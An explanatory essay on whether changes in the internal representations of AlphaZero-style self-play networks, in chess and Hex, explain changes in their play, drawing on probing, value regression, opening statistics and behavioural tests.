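# Do changes in a game-playing network's representations explain changes in its play?

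## What would it mean for a change inside the network to explain a change in play?

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself. It starts with only the rules, plays random moves at first, never sees a human game, and ends well above human strength. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained separate copies for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The chess copy overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training.

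Two things change while such a program trains. Its neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, called activations, which come to carry new information, for instance about how exposed each king is. The program also plays different moves. The first change may explain the second. For example, a network might begin to defend its king because its activations now carry information about whether the king is in danger. One aim of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the preprint of a study that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) later published in a journal under the same title, is to find out how "changing representations give rise to changing behaviours". That wording presupposes that they do, which may well be right, but a record of both changes is not enough to establish it.

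### How the network learns

Chess programs have had two parts since a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes them as a search function, which simulates the way many human players look ahead in their heads, and an evaluation function, which scores a position. In AlphaZero, a neural network scores positions and also suggests moves.

The network consists of a torso, which is a stack of layers that every position passes through, and two heads. The torso has 20 blocks in the version that McGrath and colleagues examined. Each block computes a correction and adds it to what it received. If zₗ is the activations after block l, then zₗ₊₁ = zₗ + F(zₗ), where F is the next block's own function. The policy head turns the final activations into p, a probability for every move. The value head turns the same activations into v, a forecast of the result between −1 for a loss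 and 1 for a win. The whole network is therefore a function of the position x, written p, v = f(x). The probabilities p are called the prior because the program has them before it searches.

The search is a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates continuations from the current position, 800 per move during AlphaZero's training. Each simulation repeatedly picks the move with the highest Q + U until it reaches a new position. Q is the average value of the positions reached so far through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the move's prior and N is the number of earlier visits, so a move with a high prior is tried early and its bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. At the new position, the network supplies move priors and a value, and the search updates the averages along the path. A move's final share of the visits measures how strongly the search favors it.

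Training repeats a loop:

1. The current network, with its search, plays both sides of a game. It draws each move at random in proportion to the visits, and some noise in the prior makes it try unlikely moves now and then.
2. Each position goes into a buffer together with π, the share of visits that each move received, and r, the result of the game (−1, 0 or 1).
3. Gradient descent, a procedure that nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces an error, adjusts the network on batches of positions from the buffer.
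4. The updated network plays the next games.

The error, or loss, has three terms:

L = (r − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls the value head's forecast towards the actual result. The sum over moves a pulls the prior towards the visit shares, so the policy head learns to predict those shares without the 800 simulations used to produce them. The last term keeps the parameters θ small, and c sets how strongly it does so.

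Silver and colleagues trained their chess network for 700,000 steps on 44 million games. McGrath and colleagues trained theirs for a million steps, using a buffer that held the latest million positions. They replaced the network that plays the games only every 1,000 steps, so the network in training often learned from games played by a slightly older copy. In self-play, a change in the network's moves also changes the examples it later learns from, which doesn't happen when a network learns from recorded games. Researchers can compare the network with its earlier versions by using saved copies of its parameters, called checkpoints.

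Search greatly strengthened AlphaGo Zero, the Go program on which AlphaZero builds. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator". The program reached an Elo rating of 3,055 when it took the move with the highest prior, and 5,185 when it used search. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four. So "the network defends its king" could mean either that the prior favours the defending move or that the program plays that move after a search. McGrath and colleagues worked with the prior, and they point out that the move it favours is not necessarily the one AlphaZero would play with search switched on.

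### Three places where a move can change

Suppose White has castled and Black's queen and rook are gathering in front of the white king. White can win a pawn on the far side of the board or bring a knight back to guard the king. An early checkpoint takes the pawn, while a later one reliably retreats the knight in positions like this.

In a traditional engine, one could look up what had changed. The Stockfish of that time scored a quiet position by adding up hand-written features, such as king safety, each multiplied by a weight. If it began to defend its king, a programmer might have written a better king-safety feature, or the weight on the old one might have increased. AlphaZero's network has counterparts to both the features and the weights, but neither is labeled, and gradient descent changes both at every training step.

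The counterpart to the feature is the representation, which is the information about the position that a layer's activations carry in a form later layers could use. The board already determines how exposed the king is, so no layer can add information about that. But computation can make the information more accessible to an observer with limited means, such as one restricted to linear functions, as McGrath and colleagues explain. In the early checkpoint, information about the king's danger might be spread across the placement of a dozen pieces. If the later checkpoint combines it into one quantity that the heads can use, the representation has changed.

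The counterpart to the weight is the readout, the way later layers and the heads turn a representation into a move or a value. Perhaps the early network already represented the danger, but its policy head gave it almost no weight. This is plausible because the two heads share a torso. An exposed king helps to predict who will win, so training the value head could build the representation well before the policy head uses it. When Silver and colleagues compared shared and separate networks for Go, sharing slightly lowered the accuracy of move prediction but raised playing strength by around 600 Elo. They credit this mainly to a common representation that serves both tasks, but their comparison does not show which head's training built which part of it.

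Suppose a researcher cuts the network at layer l. At training step t, the layers up to the cut compute zₗ = hₜ(x), and the layers after it compute p, v = gₜ(zₗ). New information in the output of h is a change of representation, and a change in g is a change of readout. Which of these the researcher finds depends on where they cut. If blocks 5 to 10 learn to work out the king's danger from the placement of the pieces, a cut after block 10 will show a new representation, while a cut after block 4 will show only a new readout. A claim about "the representation" is therefore incomplete unless it names the layer.

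Search can also change the move, because it combines priors and values from many positions. Suppose the prior is 0.6 for the pawn capture and 0.1 for the knight retreat, Q starts at 0 for both, and the bonus is simplified to P/(1 + N). As long as the value head scores the positions behind both moves at 0, only the bonus matters, and the capture gets about six visits for every visit to the retreat. If the value head changes to score the positions behind the capture at −0.5 while the prior stays the same, the capture still gets the first visit, since 0.6 is greater than 0.1. After that, Q plus the bonus is −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 for the capture and 0.1 for the retreat, so all the remaining visits go to the retreat. The program now guards its king, although the policy head's output for this position is unchanged. The value head's new score may rest on a new representation, but of positions further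 down the tree, which a study of the position on the board would miss. Running more simulations can have the same effect even if no parameter changes.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that the new representation explains the knight retreat may mean only that the two changes occurred together. To check this, researchers need to measure both. They usually measure the representation with a probe, a small model that learns to predict a concept (here a score for king safety) from a layer's activations while the network itself stays fixed. They can measure play with a behavioural test, a constructed position in which a player that can use the concept must choose particular moves. The claim is true if the probe's accuracy and the rate of knight retreats rise over the same stretch of training, and false if one rises while the other stays flat. *Acquisition of Chess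 Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports a coincidence of this sort. But a network that is getting better at chess improves in many ways at once, and the retreat may be due entirely to another skill learned in the same period, such as spotting attacks on pieces in general. McGrath and colleagues themselves say that methods of this kind show correlation and not causation.

A stronger claim is that the representation changed first. This is true if, at some checkpoint, the probe already reads king safety well but the network still takes the pawn, and the retreats begin later. It is false if the retreats begin first, which could happen if the network had learned a habit that needs no estimate of danger, such as keeping a knight near the castled king. If the representation changed first, it is harder to argue that the new play produced it, but a common cause could still have acted on both with different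 delays. The apparent order also depends heavily on how the two changes are measured, since a sensitive probe paired with a very demanding test position will tend to put the representation first. A representation could also cause the new play without measurably preceding it, if the representation and its use grew together a little at a time.

Testing whether the finished network uses the representation involves only one set of parameters and requires intervening on the activations. Ablation removes or neutralises part of the activations to see how the output changes. Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another, say from a position where the king is safe, to see whether the output changes to match. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the output in a predicted way, here towards guarding a king that nothing threatens. The network uses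 the representation if removing the king-safety information makes it go back to grabbing the pawn while the rest of its chess stays intact. If the knight still retreats, the claim is false. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* only outlines such interventions.

A finished network may rely on a representation that did not cause its play to change. For example, a network might learn to guard its king with a simple rule at step 30,000, then switch to estimating the danger to the king at step 200,000, making the same moves throughout. Ablating that estimate at the end of training would wreck the network's defence, even though the estimate had no part in how the defence began.

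The strongest claim is that acquiring the representation during training caused the new play. This means that if the network had not acquired a usable estimate of the king's danger, and its training had otherwise been the same, it would not have begun to retreat the knight when it did. The most direct evidence would be a second training run in which something blocks the representation and the defence fails to appear. If the network in the blocked run still learns to defend at the same point in training, it did not need the representation, although it may have relied on it in the original run and found a substitute in the second. The block must also leave the rest of training unchanged, which is difficult when a network that plays differently produces different games to learn from.

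A change in the network can also explain only part of a change in play. Mediation is the share of a cause's effect that passes through a named intermediate variable. Here the cause is the training between two checkpoints, and the variable is the king-safety representation. If the prior for the knight retreat rises from 0.10 to 0.70 between the checkpoints, and drops to 0.25 when a researcher removes the king-safety information from the later one, then 0.45 of the 0.60 rise, or three quarters, depends on that information. The rest has some other source, perhaps a higher prior for knight moves near the king in general. This calculation holds only if the researcher removed king-safety information and nothing else, and if the early checkpoint didn't use any traces of that information it had. It also compares only the two checkpoints, so it would count the representation's full contribution even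 if the representation had merely replaced an older habit between them.

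## What changes inside a chess network, and in its play, as it trains?

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* is still the main record of how one program's representations and play both changed during training. McGrath and colleagues examined checkpoints from a self-play run of a million training steps. They measured which human chess concepts a probe could recover from each layer of each checkpoint, how closely the value head's predictions tracked those concepts, and which opening moves the prior favoured. They also retrained the system from other random seeds, which shows how much of what they found was specific to one run.

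### How to recover a concept from a layer

A concept here is any function that turns a position into a number. "Has the bishop pair" is 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. King safety is a continuous score. McGrath and colleagues used the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation function and wrote code for 116 more concepts. A program computes all of these from the board, so they could label as many positions as they liked without human help.

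Let z be the activations of one layer at one checkpoint, and c(x) the concept's value in position x. The probe is a weighted sum, g(z) = w·z + b, with weights that minimise

average of (g(z) − c(x))² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

A layer of this network outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 numbers. A probe with that many weights could fit chance patterns in its training positions. The penalty λ Σ|wᵢ| limits this by pushing most weights to exactly zero, which is why the probe is called sparse. McGrath and colleagues chose λ by checking performance on held-out data. For yes-or-no concepts, they passed the probe's weighted sum through a logistic function, which converts it to a value between 0 and 1. They trained a new probe for every concept, layer and checkpoint.

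The probe is linear because a more powerful one could work out king safety for itself from the placement of the pieces, and its success would reveal little about the network. A linear probe can only weight and add its inputs, so if it does well, the network has already done most of the computation. However, it misses information that a weighted sum can't extract but a later block could, since the blocks are nonlinear.

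For concepts on a continuous scale, the score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average and both sums run over positions the probe has not met. An r² of 0 means that the probe does no better than guessing the average every time. An r² of 0.75 means that its squared error is a quarter of what that guess would give. For yes-or-no concepts McGrath and colleagues used the share of correct answers, rescaled so that coin-flipping scores zero.

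All the positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human chess. Every checkpoint used the same positions, up to 100,000 for training a probe and 30,000 for testing it. The network's own games change as it learns, so if each checkpoint had supplied its own positions, a score could have risen just because stronger players reach positions whose king safety is easier to predict. A drawback of the fixed set is that early in training the network learns from near-random games, which look nothing like the archive, so it may carry usable information about its own positions before the probes detect any.

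A good score at layer 10 doesn't by itself show that the network learned anything, and McGrath and colleagues ran three controls:

- They probed the raw input. A difference in pawns, for instance, is a plain sum over squares, so a linear probe should be able to find it before the network has done anything.
- They probed the untrained network at step 0, because even random layers turn the board into thousands of new combinations that a linear model can exploit.
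- They probed for random targets instead of concepts, to see whether the probe was simply memorising positions. That score was zero everywhere.

With these controls in place, a score that rises over training reflects a change in the network's representations. But the controls can't establish that the network represents a concept such as king safety, rather than something that usually accompanies it, such as the number of enemy pieces near the king. They also don't show that later parts of the network use the information. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), a study of language models that play Go, makes the same distinction between decoding a concept and applying it in a move.

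### When and where the concepts appear

McGrath and colleagues plotted each concept's score against training step and layer in what they called a what–when–where plot. For many concepts, the score stays low in every layer until about step 32,000, roughly 3% of the way through training. After that, it rises steeply from block to block early in the network, then levels off, typically by block 10 of 20. In the preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, by step 64,000 the probe for Stockfish 8's total score, its overall evaluation of a position, has an r² above 0.75 after ten blocks.

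One exception to this pattern is detecting a threat of mate in one, which requires looking a move ahead. Accuracy on this task keeps rising through the whole depth of the network.

At the end of training, McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of errors made by the layer 10 probe for Stockfish's total score. In twelve of these positions the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. They suggest that this is because Stockfish searches deeper when pieces are being traded, so its static evaluation doesn't have to account for how the trade ends. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the trade, so its network's evaluation has to account for the rest. If they are right, the probe's r² falls below 1 partly because the network has information that Stockfish's evaluation function lacks, and the shortfall is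 a poor measure of how much chess the network has yet to learn.

### Why some concepts fade in the late layers

After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score becomes harder to recover from AlphaZero's later layers. Stockfish's threats score becomes more predictable as AlphaZero improves, and then less predictable. Stockfish's imbalance score, an adjustment for unusual combinations of pieces, is recoverable from early layers but not from the last layer of the torso.

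As the network gets good at chess, it loses information about who has more pieces. Each block adds its output to its input, so a record of material would survive by default, and later blocks have to overwrite or swamp it. But the last layer feeds only the two heads, which are small. The value head, for example, is one convolution followed by a single layer that outputs the forecast. The torso must therefore deliver something close to a finished answer. If White is a rook ahead but about to be mated, the material count is useful in earlier blocks, but once the network has computed a forecast near −1, neither head needs a separate record of the rook.

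The falling r² could have other causes. AlphaZero's estimate of threats may have become better than Stockfish's, so a probe trained to reproduce Stockfish's numbers would do worse as the network improved. That would fit the rise and fall of the threats score. The network may also still represent the information, but in a nonlinear form. We can't distinguish between these explanations using linear probes alone.

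McGrath and colleagues think the later blocks either select moves or compute features outside their list of concepts. They also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without naming any concept in advance, and most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) gives some reason to expect features that no human list contains. Its researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for new concepts, using the program's training history to pick out complex positions, and checked that each concept could be taught to another AI agent. They also found features in AlphaZero's games that human games lack.

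A fully trained network shows a similar division by depth. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) covers a network from Leela Chess Zero, another self-taught engine, and relates the moves favoured at each layer to 93 Stockfish concepts. The preferences are erratic in the early layers, steady in layers 6 to 10, and then shift smoothly in the late layers as playing strength rises. So the layers that most determine the move may be the ones where probes for human concepts are least informative. In AlphaZero, most concept scores level off about ten blocks before the output heads.

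### How the value head's forecasts follow the concepts

The probes connect activations to concepts. To connect concepts to an output, McGrath and colleagues fitted a second model at each checkpoint, which they call value regression:

v̂ = tanh(w·c(x) + b)

Here c(x) is a list of concept values for a position, v̂ is the model's estimate of the value head's forecast, and tanh keeps that estimate between −1 and 1. The weights w show how strongly the forecast changes with each concept.

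The first analysis used only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, with a weight for each type of piece. Dividing each weight by the pawn's gives every piece a value in pawns, as in a beginner's chess book. These values converge towards the conventional ones after 128,000 training steps, although no one had programmed the conventional values into the network.

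Next they used six of Stockfish's broader scores, rescaled so that their weights are comparable. At the start, no weight differs reliably from zero. The weights on material and space (control of territory) are the first to differ, at 2,000 steps. Those on king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) follow only after 8,000 steps, and they grow substantially only from 32,000 steps, when the probe scores for these three also rise sharply. Imbalance has a small weight at 32,000 steps, which then falls back to about zero.

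McGrath and colleagues say the network largely learned material and its importance between steps 10,000 and 30,000 and refined it afterwards. Their timing for mobility is slightly inconsistent. In one passage they say the value head incorporates mobility progressively over the same period, but in another they say mobility's weight grows substantially only from step 32,000 onwards. The difference matters because the openings start to change at around step 25,000, so it is unclear whether mobility had much influence on the value head before then.

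The two analyses together don't show that the network uses its king-safety information to make its forecast. The probe shows that the activations contain king safety, and value regression shows that king safety predicts the forecast, but value regression doesn't use the activations. It relates the network's output to c(x), which Stockfish's code computes from the board. A network could encode king safety in layer 10 without using it in the forecast, which could depend instead on the number of attacking pieces near the king. King safety would then still score well with the probe and get a weight in the regression, because exposed kings and nearby attackers tend to occur together. Including several concepts in the regression at once reduces this problem but can't remove it, since the concept that the forecast depends on may not be among them.

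Imbalance is the most persuasive case, because it is absent from the last torso layer and has almost no weight in the forecast. Even so, McGrath and colleagues say only that its absence from that layer is consistent with imbalance playing no direct role.

The measurements also involve different heads of the network, since value regression concerns the value head's forecast of the result, while the opening preferences come from the policy head. None of them relates a concept to the probability of a particular move.

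### What the program played

White has 20 legal first moves, and the untrained network's prior is spread almost evenly over them. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures that spread in bits and is 4.32 bits for 20 equally likely moves. After a million steps, the prior's entropy had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three training runs, according to the preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. The average, 2.86 bits, is equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves.

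Lower entropy does not by itself show understanding. In recorded human play, entropy rose instead, from 0.33 bits in the years 1400 to 1800, when almost everyone opened with the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits in top-level games at the end of the twentieth century. Which moves the network came to prefer, and when, matters more.

The network's prior over opening moves stays roughly uniform for the first 25,000 steps. Then 1. e4 and 1. d4, the two-square advances of the king's pawn and the queen's pawn, quickly gain probability. McGrath and colleagues report that the network fully adopts 1. e4 within a window of 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. Black's answers to 1. e4 change in the same period. Four standard replies (1…c5, c6, e5 and e6) together start with 20% of the probability, the uniform share for four of 20 moves, and reach 80% by about step 60,000. After 1. e4 e5, the network adopts both 2.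 d4 and 2. ♘f3, then drops 2. d4 almost at once. Growing general knowledge of material or mobility doesn't obviously predict that reversal. It also doesn't determine every choice between good moves, since the preferred reply to the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, differs from one training run to another.

Play changed similarly during training in Go. Plaat recounts that AlphaGo Zero favoured different joseki, the standard sequences for opening play in a corner, at different stages of self-play, starting with a beginner's sequence and moving on to better ones. This account covers only play, so these changes can't be compared with changes inside the network.

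Openings are a narrow sample of chess, and McGrath and colleagues also had checkpoints play each other. Kramnik examined the games before he had seen the other results. He thought the network at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material and so entered exchanges that lost pieces, while the 32,000-step version had a solid grasp. The later version won all of their 100 games. He saw king safety as the main difference between the 32,000-step and 64,000-step versions, with the earlier one underestimating its opponent's attacks and overestimating its own. The later version won 79 games, drew 20 and lost one. At 128,000 steps the network was better still at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted pieces that the 64,000-step version sacrificed, defended well, and won with the extra material. Its reported 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses add up to 80 games instead of 100, so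 one figure is presumably a misprint.

Kramnik judged that the network learned about material first and king safety later, which agrees with the value regression. He hadn't seen the curves, so his judgment is better evidence than a commentary written to fit them. But it is still one expert's impression, framed in concepts any grandmaster would use, and he also found the 64,000-step version somewhat stronger in every respect. AlphaZero normally plays with search, so the games may reflect more than the prior, while the opening statistics describe only the prior.

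The preprint also includes matches from tactical and from positional openings, a sensible way to check whether a gain in strength is concentrated in one type of position. If knowledge of king safety caused the improvement, the later checkpoint should gain most where attacks are common. But calculating exchanges more accurately would also help most in those positions, so even a clear difference would have more than one possible explanation.

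### Could better training games account for both changes?

McGrath and colleagues point out that the steep part of the concept curves coincides with the dramatic shift in openings. They hypothesise that this is when the network "understands" the right concepts to recognise good opening lines. They don't claim to have shown this, and say they avoided causal methods because they didn't want to assume a causal graph that might misrepresent the mechanism.

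I think the coincidence is well supported, since it appears in several measurements, but its absence would be surprising. Suppose a probe scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 at five successive checkpoints, while the four standard replies to 1. e4 together have 20%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 80% of the prior. The correlation is 0.99, but any other skill that improved over the same checkpoints would correlate about as well.

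Better training games are the most obvious common cause. While both sides play almost at random, the result of a game is poor evidence about any position in it, and the visit shares from the search are poor evidence about which moves are good. Both become informative once the program stops giving pieces away. Training on the results then teaches the torso to pick out king safety and mobility, because these now help predict who wins. Training on the visit shares teaches the policy head to prefer 1. e4. Both curves would rise together even if the policy head did not use king safety or mobility to choose that move.

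Every game begins from the same position, so the network can learn a good first move as a response to that one input, much as a beginner memorises an opening. Mobility may still have played a part in how the network learned that response. If the value head came to rate positions with active pieces more highly, the search would visit 1. e4 more often, and the policy head would learn to match those visits. The new representation would then have helped cause the new opening through the training data, so removing mobility information from the finished network might leave its first move unchanged.

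In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) show how much the training games can affect a network. They trained AlphaZero-style programs by self-play in 9×9 Gomoku (five in a row) and 19×19 Go. In some runs, a hand-written module steered the search during training towards urgent tactical moves, such as blocking a row of four or rescuing stones from capture. The module never supplied an input to the network, and the reward, architecture and loss stayed the same. Versions with the same seed started from identical parameters.

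After 40 rounds of training, Li and colleagues switched the module off and tested how often each program made a forced defensive move, using an ordinary search of 32 simulations. In Gomoku, the rate was 13.8% for the program trained without the module and 26.3% for the program trained with the module restricting its search to urgent moves. In Go, the rates were 0.6% and 33.8%. The prior also changed. The probability it gave to tactical moves rose from 0.3% to 24% in Go, but only from 2.5% to 3.4% in Gomoku. Changing the search that generates the training games is therefore enough to change what the network later plays without the module.

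These programs were weak by AlphaZero's standards. The measurements cover only play and move probabilities, so they can't show which representations changed. However, the guided program's advantage was 17.3 percentage points on defensive patterns of the kind the network had trained on and only 1.3 points on structurally new ones, which hints that the new play did not rest on a general concept of a forced defence.

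### What later work adds

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated McGrath and colleagues' checkpoint-by-checkpoint probing in chess or Go, though one may exist. Several studies partly overlap with that work.

Some studies track a network's outputs over training. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) tracks AlphaZero's loss on up to 100,000 individual positions, which avoids choosing concepts in advance but doesn't show what information the network used in each one. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) follows a network that learned from recorded play rather than self-play. In an example puzzle, the network first learned to move only its own pieces, and later to pick the right one. Across many boards, it learned to produce a single legal move before it could identify all of them, and it learned each skill on familiar types of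 position before unfamiliar ones. Without probes, however, this sequence can't be matched to changes inside the network.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probes checkpoints of an agent that learned the single-player puzzle game Sokoban by reinforcement learning. The probed concepts concern the agent's future moves, such as the direction in which it will push a box off a given square. Probes retrained every million steps of experience showed that these representations largely emerged within the first 50 million of 250 million steps. Unlike labels for king safety, the correct labels for these concepts depend on the agent's behaviour, so the same square can have a different label at the next checkpoint. A rising probe score may therefore partly reflect behaviour that has become more regular and easier to predict.

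*Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, a network trained on human games to predict the moves of players at a chosen skill level. Linear probes for 172 concepts, trained separately at 11 skill settings on the same positions, were about equally accurate at every setting. This held for king safety and tactical patterns too. The settings belong to one finished network, so the result is not direct evidence about training. But it undercuts the assumption that weaker play must come with less decodable knowledge. It therefore also undercuts the inference that if probe accuracy and playing strength rise together during training, the first explains the second. To learn more from checkpoints, researchers need to measure separately whether a network represents a concept and whether it can act on it, as *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) does for a self-play program in Hex.

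## Which comes first in self-play, the new representation or the new play?

Hex is a two-player game on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Players take turns putting a stone in an empty cell, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones wins. Stones never move or leave the board, and no game ends in a draw. Hex players have named many small patterns of stones that guarantee a connection, so researchers can build positions in which a player who can't use a given pattern loses.

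In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Charles Lovering, Jessica Zosa Forde and colleagues followed nine concepts through the training of an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex on a 9×9 board. The program was one of about 200 that Jones (2021) trained entirely by self-play for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Its network has eight layers of 512 neurons, and its search builds a tree of 64 positions for each move. When it moved first, which guarantees a win in Hex with perfect play, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of this size. At each of 21 checkpoints from the training run, Lovering and colleagues measured which concepts a probe could recover and which ones the program could use, with and without search.

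### How to test for a bridge

The bridge is the simplest of the nine concepts. Two black stones don't touch each other, but both touch the same two empty cells. If White fills one cell, Black fills the other, so White can't separate the stones. The crescent, trapezoid and span are larger patterns that work in a similar way, and an edge pattern connects a stone to a side of the board. The bottleneck and the escape decide who wins a ladder, in which one player keeps pushing and the other keeps blocking. A move is wasted in a dead cell, which can't affect the result whoever fills it, or in a captured cell, which effectively belongs to one player already.

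For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated about 2,500 boards. Some had the pattern somewhere among random enemy stones, and the others had the same number of stones but with the pattern's own stones scattered. Each concept had a connected version, in which the pattern already connects to the player's sides of the board so that using it wins the game, and an unconnected version, in which it doesn't. The team then trained a linear probe on each layer to detect the pattern. In the finished network, the probes did best on connected patterns in the final layers and on unconnected patterns in the middle layers.

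A probe might do well because the pattern is easy to spot in any list of stones, so Lovering and colleagues also trained probes on scrambled boards. They used one fixed shuffle, under which a stone from a particular cell always lands in the same new cell. A scrambled board contains the same information as the original and keeps the same label, but cells that used to touch no longer do, and the position means nothing in Hex. They then calculated

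selectivity = accuracy on real boards − accuracy on scrambled boards

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on scrambled ones, so a probe that scores 90% and 65% has a selectivity of 25 points. High selectivity means that a pattern is easier to read from the network's activations when it is a real Hex pattern. Part of the difference may arise because scrambled boards are unlike any in the network's training, which may make its activations less informative about them in general. The ladder concepts have low selectivity, perhaps because they occur along the sides of the board, where there are few arrangements to tell apart.

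The behavioural tests use 100 boards per concept. For the bridge, a test works like this:

1. Two black stones form a bridge across A and B. Black chains connect one stone to the top of the board and the other to the bottom.
2. White chains run from the left and right sides up to the bridge, so that White needs only A and B to complete a connection. Random stones elsewhere make the position legal.
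3. White plays A.
4. If the program, as Black, plays B, it joins top to bottom, wins the game and passes the test. If it plays anywhere else, White takes B, wins, and the program fails.

The test includes a threat from White because the program is trained to win but not to win quickly. In one position from self-play, the program had three bridges and a certain win, but it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Without a threat, a program that can use the bridge might play elsewhere first and fail the test. Pass rates were indeed lower on boards where White's chains did not reach the pattern.

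The threat also makes the test less specific. A program that has learned only to block a chain that is about to win would also play B. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to all the patterns they tested this way. They reply that pass rates differ somewhat between concepts, and that the program would still need the concept to block. That reply is less convincing for the bridge, where a single cell both completes Black's chain and stops White's.

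In the tests for dead and captured cells, the program passes if it never fills those cells while playing the game out against itself. The finished program still failed about a quarter of these tests.

### The search passes first

Play with search begins to improve on the tests about halfway through training, and play without search improves later. By the end, the program can use all the positive concepts to win. Before the program reliably chooses the correct move, there is a rise in the share of boards on which the search scores that move more than one standard deviation above the average move. Lovering and colleagues take this as evidence of "pre-conceptual" information. For the bridge, this information turns into correct play about 60% of the way through training.

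They wondered whether this early information was the layout of the board. The network receives the board as a flat list and has to learn which cells are neighbours. To find out when it learns this, they compared the first-layer weights for each cell. Neighbouring cells developed similar weights only after the first gains on the behavioural tests, so the network did not learn the board first and the concepts afterwards. The learned neighbours nearly matched the real ones by the 15th of 20 checkpoints.

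To compare the behavioural tests with the probes, Lovering and colleagues treated each curve as starting to rise at the first checkpoint where it was 5% above its baseline. By this criterion, results on the behavioural tests start improving before probe accuracy does, although both stop rising near the end of training. The ladder concepts are an exception, because the probes detect them easily.

These dates need some care because Jones spaced the checkpoints exponentially, each at a roughly constant multiple of the computation used for the one before. The progress axis in the Hex study starts at 5%, or one twentieth, which suggests that it counts checkpoints rather than computation. If the schedule spans a factor of 10,000, for example, the middle checkpoint comes after only 1% of the computation, while the gap between the last two covers more than a third of it. Many changes can happen within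 such a gap, and we can't tell their order from the checkpoints.

Lovering and colleagues attribute this sequence to how AlphaZero learns. The search finds the winning reply by trying it. The policy head then trains to match the search's choices, and the network learns the concept in the process. They point out that training the value head could instead have built a representation of bridges first, which the search might then have used.

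Independent evidence suggests that a network can absorb only part of what a search does. When Li and colleagues switched the tactical module back on in their trained Gomoku and Go programs, the programs made nearly every forced defence. Judging by the rates without the module, it still supplied roughly six sevenths of these defences in Gomoku and two thirds in Go. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports a similar gap in ordinary AlphaZero training, on a game that ends in a tie under perfect play. The program became strong very quickly with search, but it played considerably worse when it chose moves from the policy head alone.

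### Does the search really lead the representation?

The 5% criterion makes behavioural tests appear to improve before the probe. Imagine that one underlying skill, s, grows from 0 to 1 during training and that both measures rise linearly with it. The pass rate goes from 0 to 100%. The probe answers a yes-or-no question, so guessing gets 50%, and its accuracy might go from 60% to 100%. If a first improvement is a rise of five percentage points, the pass rate first improves at s = 0.05 and the probe at s = 0.125. If it is a rise of 5% relative to the starting value, the pass rate improves almost at once and the probe at s = 0.075. Play appears to come first under both definitions, even though both measures track the same skill. It would be fairer to date each curve by the checkpoint at which it has covered half its total rise, which is s = 0.5 for both.

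The two measures also use different boards, since the probe dates average over connected and unconnected patterns, while the behavioural tests contain only connected ones. If the network learns to represent unconnected patterns later than connected ones, the average gives a later date for the representation than connected patterns alone would.

A more basic problem is that a probe reads only the network, while play with search also uses the rules of the game. In the bridge test, Black's correct move ends the game. A search scores a finished game by its actual result, so once it has tried that move it has found a certain win, whatever the network's activations contain. Whether it tries the move depends on the prior and on the size of the tree, which here was 64 positions. Jones compared trees of 1 to 512 positions and found that a larger one can make the same checkpoint substantially stronger.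 With a larger tree, the network would probably also have passed the behavioural tests at an earlier checkpoint, while with a tree of one position, only the prior would have determined the move. The search's lead over the probes is therefore partly a result of the tree size the researchers chose.

But search can't account for the improvement by itself, because its procedure is the same at every checkpoint and only the network's parameters differ. If the program with search fails the bridge test at one checkpoint and passes it at a later one, a change in the network must be responsible, even if the probe for bridges has not yet detected anything. Perhaps the prior no longer directed visits to hopeless cells, or the value head had become better at judging nearly finished games. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that search improves on the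 network's policy only if its value estimates are accurate enough. The network may also have carried some information about bridges that the probes could not yet detect. "The search found it first" is a fair summary of the pass rates, but it omits the change in the network that made this possible.

A better comparison would set the probes against play without search, since both then depend on a single pass through the same network. There are two informative outcomes:

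- The policy head picks B while the probes are still at their starting level in every layer. The network would then be choosing the right move without a bridge representation that a linear probe can read. It might be using something simpler, such as a sign that White is one cell away from winning.
- The probes find the bridge several checkpoints before the policy head picks B. The representation would then have been available for some time, and the change in play would have had to wait for the readout.

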